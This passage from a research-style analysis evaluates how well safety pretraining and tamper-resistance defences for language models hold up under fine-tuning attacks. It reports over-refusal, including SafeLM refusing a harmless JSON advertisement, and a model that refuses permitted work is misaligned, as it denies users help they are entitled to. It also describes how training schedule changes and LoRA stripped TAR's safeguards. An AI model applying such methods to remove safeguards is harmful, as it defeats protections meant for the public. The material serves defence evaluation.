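Replacing the developers' own training code with a standard trainer from Hugging Face also made the attacks more reliable against both defences, although the stated settings were the same. The two programs differed in details such as which tokens counted towards the loss. Papers rarely report these details, so even a complete row in the table above would not fully specify a training run.

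### Why a slower start broke TAR

In the original attacks on TAR, the first few steps produced extremely large gradients and the loss jumped. Qi and colleagues suspect that the resulting updates damaged the model so badly that it couldn't recover the knowledge. When they lengthened the warm-up from 30 steps to 100 and then lowered the learning rate gradually instead of holding it constant, the loss fell smoothly and the attack succeeded consistently.

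Much of TAR's apparent durability therefore came from an unstable start to training, which a more careful schedule avoids. SafeLM is less likely to have this weakness, because its developers changed its training text and did not train it to resist fine-tuning. But seeds, learning rates and training software could still change its results.

Switching from full fine-tuning to LoRA also largely broke TAR, even with the same learning rate, batch size and number of steps. TAR's developers had reported this result but hadn't emphasised it. Guo and colleagues, however, found that only full fine-tuning did damage when the data was harmless. A test that uses only one method can therefore miss the more damaging one, and there is no general rule for which method is more damaging.

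The format of the test questions also affected measured accuracy. The first version of TAR scored near chance on WMDP-Bio in the standard format. When Qi and colleagues put the same questions in the model's chat format and had GPT-4o or people read the answer from its full response, accuracy exceeded 45% without any fine-tuning. A second version of TAR fixed this, but it often answered harmless biology questions with nonsense, and it scored 4.8% on GSM8K, compared with 74.4% for the original model. A model this damaged can score low on dangerous knowledge partly because it has trouble answering any question.

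TAR also made the model worse at refusing. On the 330 harmful requests from the 2023 experiments, the harmfulness rate rose from 4.3% to 29.9% in the first version and to 18.8% in the second. The training was meant to remove knowledge, but it seems to have also weakened the original refusals, much as benign fine-tuning does.

### Stating what a defence withstands

Qi and colleagues argue that a claim of durability should specify which changes to a model it covers, but they don't conclude that durable safeguards are impossible. They compare such claims to safe ratings. A TL-15 rating means that a safe withstood an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, not that it can never be opened.

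They also distinguish between an average user who might remove safeguards by accident and an adversary who is trying to remove them. The two cases call for different summaries of the same runs. A school that fine-tunes a mathematics tutor will probably do it once with ordinary settings, so the average result over several seeds, with some measure of the spread, is a good guide to what it will get. An adversary can try many settings and keep whichever model works best, so the most harmful run matters more.

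By this standard, the benign results for SafeLM cover the average user but show little about the spread. *Safety Pretraining* reports one ASR per model after fine-tuning on GSM8K. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* averages over five sampled sets of answers, but not over repeated fine-tuning runs. It reports that fine-tuning took four hours on four processors, which suggests that repeating it would have taken very little compute compared with pretraining.

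More recent benchmarks try to make defences against adversaries comparable by running the same tampering tests on different open models and tracking how each one degrades. This gives developers less freedom to choose their own attacks. The benchmarks can't cover every combination of settings, though, and a defence could still do well on their attacks and fail against a slightly different one, as TAR did.

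## How can the gain in durability be measured fairly?

Most papers compare attack success rates after a single fine-tuning run. This measures how safe the models are afterwards, but not how long their safety lasted during fine-tuning. It can also favour a model that refuses too much. The true error is probably larger than the published error bars. A fairer test would be feasible.

### Three measures

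Let *A*₀(*n*) be the baseline's ASR after *n* steps of fine-tuning and *A*₁(*n*) the safety-pretrained model's ASR after the same *n* steps. The difference in ASR and the proportional reduction are

$$D(n)=A_0(n)-A_1(n),\qquad R(n)=1-\frac{A_1(n)}{A_0(n)}$$

The third measure compares steps instead of scores. Choose an ASR *a*, and let *T*₀(*a*) and *T*₁(*a*) be the number of steps each model takes to reach it. The ratio is

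$$K(a)=\frac{T_1(a)}{T_0(a)}$$

If *K*(50%) is 3, the safety-pretrained model takes three times as many steps to reach an ASR of 50%.

*Safety Pretraining* gives enough data to calculate the first two measures. The ordinary model's ASR was 38.8% after fine-tuning on GSM8K. The paper gives two conflicting figures for SafeLM without SafeBeam, so the table includes both.

| SafeLM | ASR after GSM8K | Difference | Proportional reduction |
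|---|---|---|---|
| With SafeBeam | 8.4% | 30.4 points | 78% |
| Without SafeBeam, figure in the text | 20.0% | 18.8 points | 48% |
| Without SafeBeam, figure in the charts | 23.0% | 15.8 points | 41% |

The difference in percentage points is easier to interpret than the percentage change, since 30.4 points means about 30 fewer harmful answers per 100 harmful requests. The percentage change depends on whether researchers count harmful answers or refusals. With SafeBeam, harmful answers fell by 78%, while refusals rose by 50%, from 61.2% to 91.6%.

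Neither measure subtracts a lead that a model had before fine-tuning. This hardly matters for SafeLM and its baseline, which both started near zero, but it would matter if one had started 15 points ahead.

### Two models with the same final score

Here is an invented example in which both models reach an ASR of 80% after 500 steps:

| Steps | Baseline | Safety-pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
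| 50 | 50% | 2% |
| 100 | 70% | 5% |
| 200 | 80% | 15% |
| 400 | 80% | 50% |
| 500 | 80% | 80% |

The difference is 65 points at step 200, but both the difference and the proportional reduction are zero at step 500. The safety-pretrained model takes eight times as many steps to reach an ASR of 50%, but only 2.5 times as many to reach 80%. Researchers should therefore choose the ASR for the step ratio before they see the results. If a model never reaches that ASR, they can give only a lower limit for the ratio.

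Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, reduce the whole curve to one number:

$$\mathrm{TRI}=\int_0^T S(t)\,C(t)\,dt$$

*S* is the share of questions on the biology test WMDP-Bio that the model gets wrong after *t* steps, and *C* is its average accuracy on three general tests. Multiplying them penalises a model that stays safe only because it can no longer do much. The TAR-protected Llama 3 scored well on safety but came last of eleven models because its general ability had collapsed.

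The single number loses too much information, though, because a model with *S* = 0.5 and *C* = 0.7 gets the same score as one with *S* = 0.7 and *C* = 0.5. Dahlgren and Muhamed also tested their models only every 100 steps, so they couldn't tell a collapse at step 10 from one at step 90.

Separate curves for harmfulness and ability are more informative. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) plotted both in *A Few Steps Further* for six post-training defences on four models. They trained the defended models on 9,000 harmful examples for 3,375 steps, saved 21 versions during training, and gave each undefended model the same training. In all 72 defended runs, the model ended more harmful than it started. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the defended models' average StrongREJECT scores ended between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model.

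One of their runs shows why the ability curve matters. With a defence called vulnerability-aware alignment, Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score rose to 0.363 and then fell to 0.241. Its accuracy on general tests fell from 45.5% to 25.5% during the same run. The model had probably just become worse at answering anything, but judged by its final harmfulness score alone, it would seem to have recovered some of its safety.

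### Does SafeLM simply refuse more?

A model that refused every request would have an ASR of zero, so researchers also need to measure how often the model answers harmless requests. Suppose that after the same fine-tuning, one model answers 40% of harmful requests and 95% of harmless ones, while another answers 20% and 60%. The second model's ASR is 20 points lower, but it is worse at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, because its answer rate on harmless requests is 35 points lower.

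The evidence on SafeLM seems contradictory. Li and colleagues found that it was much worse than their baseline at following instructions, while *Safety Pretraining* reports no loss of helpfulness in its results section. (The same paper's introduction mentions a modest loss.) The two tests differ in almost every respect:

| | Li and colleagues | *Safety Pretraining* |
|---|---|---|
| Test | IFEval | PHTest |
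| Requests | Ordinary tasks with rules that a program can check, such as "use no commas" | 300 harmless requests that look harmful |
| A good answer | Follows the rules exactly | Makes a relevant attempt to help |
| Comparison model | Different pretraining and post-training | Ordinary version of the same corpus, nearly the same post-training |
| Result | SafeLM 13.1%, baseline 27.4% | SafeLM at least as helpful |

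Both results can be true. A model can handle sensitive-sounding questions well and still refuse odd but harmless tasks. For example, SafeLM refused to write a nappy advertisement in JSON format, saying it couldn't help promote children's products. A model can also fail IFEval without refusing, by writing a helpful answer that contains a comma when the prompt forbids commas. And SafeLM could refuse more often than Li and colleagues' baseline but no more often than its developers' own baseline, since the developers gave both of their models plenty of refusal training.

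Li and colleagues blame SafeLM's low IFEval score on severe over-refusal, but this is probably only part of the explanation. If refusals were the only cause, SafeLM would have to refuse about half of the requests that the baseline handled correctly. On 300 everyday requests from Alpaca, it gave a helpful answer 88.7% of the time, five percentage points below the baseline. SafeLM may also have had less post-training on formatting rules.

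If five points is typical, excessive refusal could account for some of SafeLM's 15.8-point advantage after fine-tuning on GSM8K, but not most of it. This is uncertain because the five-point figure comes from a different baseline and was measured before fine-tuning, and neither paper describes repeating its helpfulness tests afterwards. Fine-tuning on mathematics could have removed unnecessary refusals along with the useful ones, or left more of them in one model than in the other.

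### What counts as a harmful answer?

The judges in these papers applied nearly opposite rules to vague or very short harmful answers. *Safety Pretraining* used a judge from the HarmBench benchmark that is instructed not to count them as successful attacks. Li and colleagues rewrote the instructions so that they do count. Counting these answers detects a loss of refusals sooner, but it can push both models' ASRs so high that little room remains for a difference. Excluding them can make a model look safe when it only lacks the ability to give a fuller answer.

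This is a particular problem with small models, which may neither refuse a request nor answer it meaningfully. Li and colleagues therefore scored some responses in two ways. In one test with adversarial suffixes, their baseline failed to refuse 89.9% of the requests, but the judge found harmful compliance in only 21.2% of its responses. For their SRP model, the figures were 7.9% and 2.9%. SRP's advantage is 82 percentage points when measured by failures to refuse and 18 when measured by harmful compliance. The proportional reductions are much closer, at 91% and 86%.

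The decoding method can also make a large difference. Suppose that, for every harmful request, a model gives a 60% probability to opening with a refusal and 40% to opening with compliance. The ASR is zero if the software always picks the most likely opening, but about 40% if it samples. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* sampled each answer and stopped after 256 tokens, while Zloczower and colleagues always took the most likely token and allowed up to 512. A fair comparison uses the same decoding method for both models and ideally reports results for more than one method.

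### Why did similar base models score 44% and 10%?

Baselines can differ by more than the effect under study. Before any post-training, SafeLM's ordinary counterpart completed 44.1% of harmful prompts. Li and colleagues' baseline has the same architecture but completed 9.89% of the prompts in JB-Completions, a set that SafeLM's developers released for this purpose.

The amount of pretraining is one likely reason. Li and colleagues' baseline was pretrained on only about a sixth as much text, so its continuations may have been less coherent and contained less that a judge would call harmful. On six tests of knowledge and common sense, the baseline averaged 47.6% and SafeLM averaged 51.7%.

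The corpora also differed, but the extra mathematics, programming questions and textbooks in SafeLM's corpus seem unlikely to contain much harmful text. The difference between the judges makes the gap harder to explain, because Li and colleagues' broader definition of harm should have raised their figure if they used it here. Differences in decoding may have contributed. Testing both base models with the same judge and decoding method would take few resources and narrow down the cause.

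Such different baselines make it hard to rank methods across papers. SRP lowered the base model's ASR from 9.89% to 2.92%, a drop of 7 percentage points, or 70% in relative terms. SafeLM's data lowered its base model's ASR from 44.1% to 28.8%, a drop of 15 points, or 35%. SafeLM's method looks about twice as effective as SRP in percentage points but half as effective in relative terms.

### How large is the error?

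Even with a perfect judge, a test on a limited number of requests gives only an estimate. If a model answers a share *p* of *m* independent requests, the standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m}}$$

For an ASR of 20% on 250 requests, the standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 250), or about 2.5 percentage points. The model's true rate on requests of that kind could easily be anywhere from 15% to 25%. For the difference between two such models, the standard error is about 3.6 points, so a lead of less than about 7 points could be due to chance. Giving both models the same requests and comparing their answers one by one usually measures the difference more precisely.

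More requests do not reduce the variation between training runs. Suppose researchers pretrain a model *P* times, fine-tune each copy *F* times and sample *S* sets of answers from each result. Leaving aside the choice of requests, the variance of the average ASR is

$$\frac{\sigma_P^2}{P}+\frac{\sigma_F^2}{PF}+\frac{\sigma_S^2}{PFS}$$

where the three σ terms are the standard deviations due to pretraining, fine-tuning and sampling. As an invented example, let them be 4, 3 and 2 points. With one run of each kind, the standard error is 5.4 points. Sampling five sets of answers from the same trained model lowers it only to 5.1. But an error bar based on those five sets alone would suggest an error of 0.9 points.

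The error bands in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* are of this last kind. Its SafeBeam results have no error bands because SafeBeam always gives the same answer to the same request. Fraser and colleagues removed the randomness from answering by always taking the most likely token, so any variation between their fine-tuned models came from fine-tuning.

That variation can reverse a ranking. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) compares two post-training defences, RepNoise and the newer BECON. These are their harmfulness scores after 20 epochs of harmful fine-tuning, where lower is better:

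| Random seed | RepNoise | BECON |
|---|---|---|
| First | 15.74 | 27.47 |
| Second | 44.35 | 24.61 |
| Third | 36.91 | 24.57 |
| Average | 32.33 | 25.55 |

The paper's main results used only the first seed, the one on which RepNoise looked better.

Variation between repeated runs can also grow as an attack continues. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), which introduced TAR, reports five repeats of one attack with the training data in different orders. The repeats gave similar results for the first 500 steps but had diverged by step 1,000. A single run may therefore be adequate for a short test but misleading for a longer one.

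### What a fair test would look like

The test should start with two models pretrained on the same number of tokens from the same source documents, one with the safety changes and one without. Both should get the same post-training and be evaluated with the same judge and decoding method. A third model should have ordinary pretraining and get the extra refusal dialogues in post-training.

The models should also have similar general ability, measured on tests easy enough for them to score well above chance. SafeLM's developers found that their models scored only 27% to 29% on MMLU, barely above chance, so MMLU could hardly detect a loss of ability. They scored about 76% on ARC-Easy, a set of simpler science questions, where a drop would be much easier to detect.

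Tests should include fine-tuning on harmless and harmful data, with full and low-rank training, at several learning rates. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried 40 settings for each combination of model and attack. They kept the most harmful result among those that lowered accuracy on a general test by no more than 10%. Without that limit, some models looked very harmful but had lost much of their ability. Picking the worst of 40 noisy results exaggerates the harm a little, so researchers should test the chosen model again on new requests.

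ASR, answers to harmless requests and general ability should be measured throughout each run. Most measurements should come early, because refusals can disappear within a few dozen steps. Zloczower and colleagues point out that the first steps of a long run use a very low learning rate during warmup. A short run with its own schedule might do the same damage in fewer steps, so the test should include some short runs.

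Repeating the fine-tuning would take fairly little compute. Three models, two kinds of data, two training methods, three learning rates and five seeds make 180 runs. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* reports 16 processor-hours per run, so all 180 would take 2,880 processor-hours, compared with roughly 5,000 for pretraining one model.

Repeating the pretraining is harder at this size, but researchers could estimate the variation with smaller models. For one experiment, Li and colleagues trained models with 360 million weights on 25 billion tokens, which takes less than 1% of the computation SafeLM needed. Pretraining several such models with different seeds would roughly indicate whether chance alone could produce a gap as large as SafeLM's 15.8 points.
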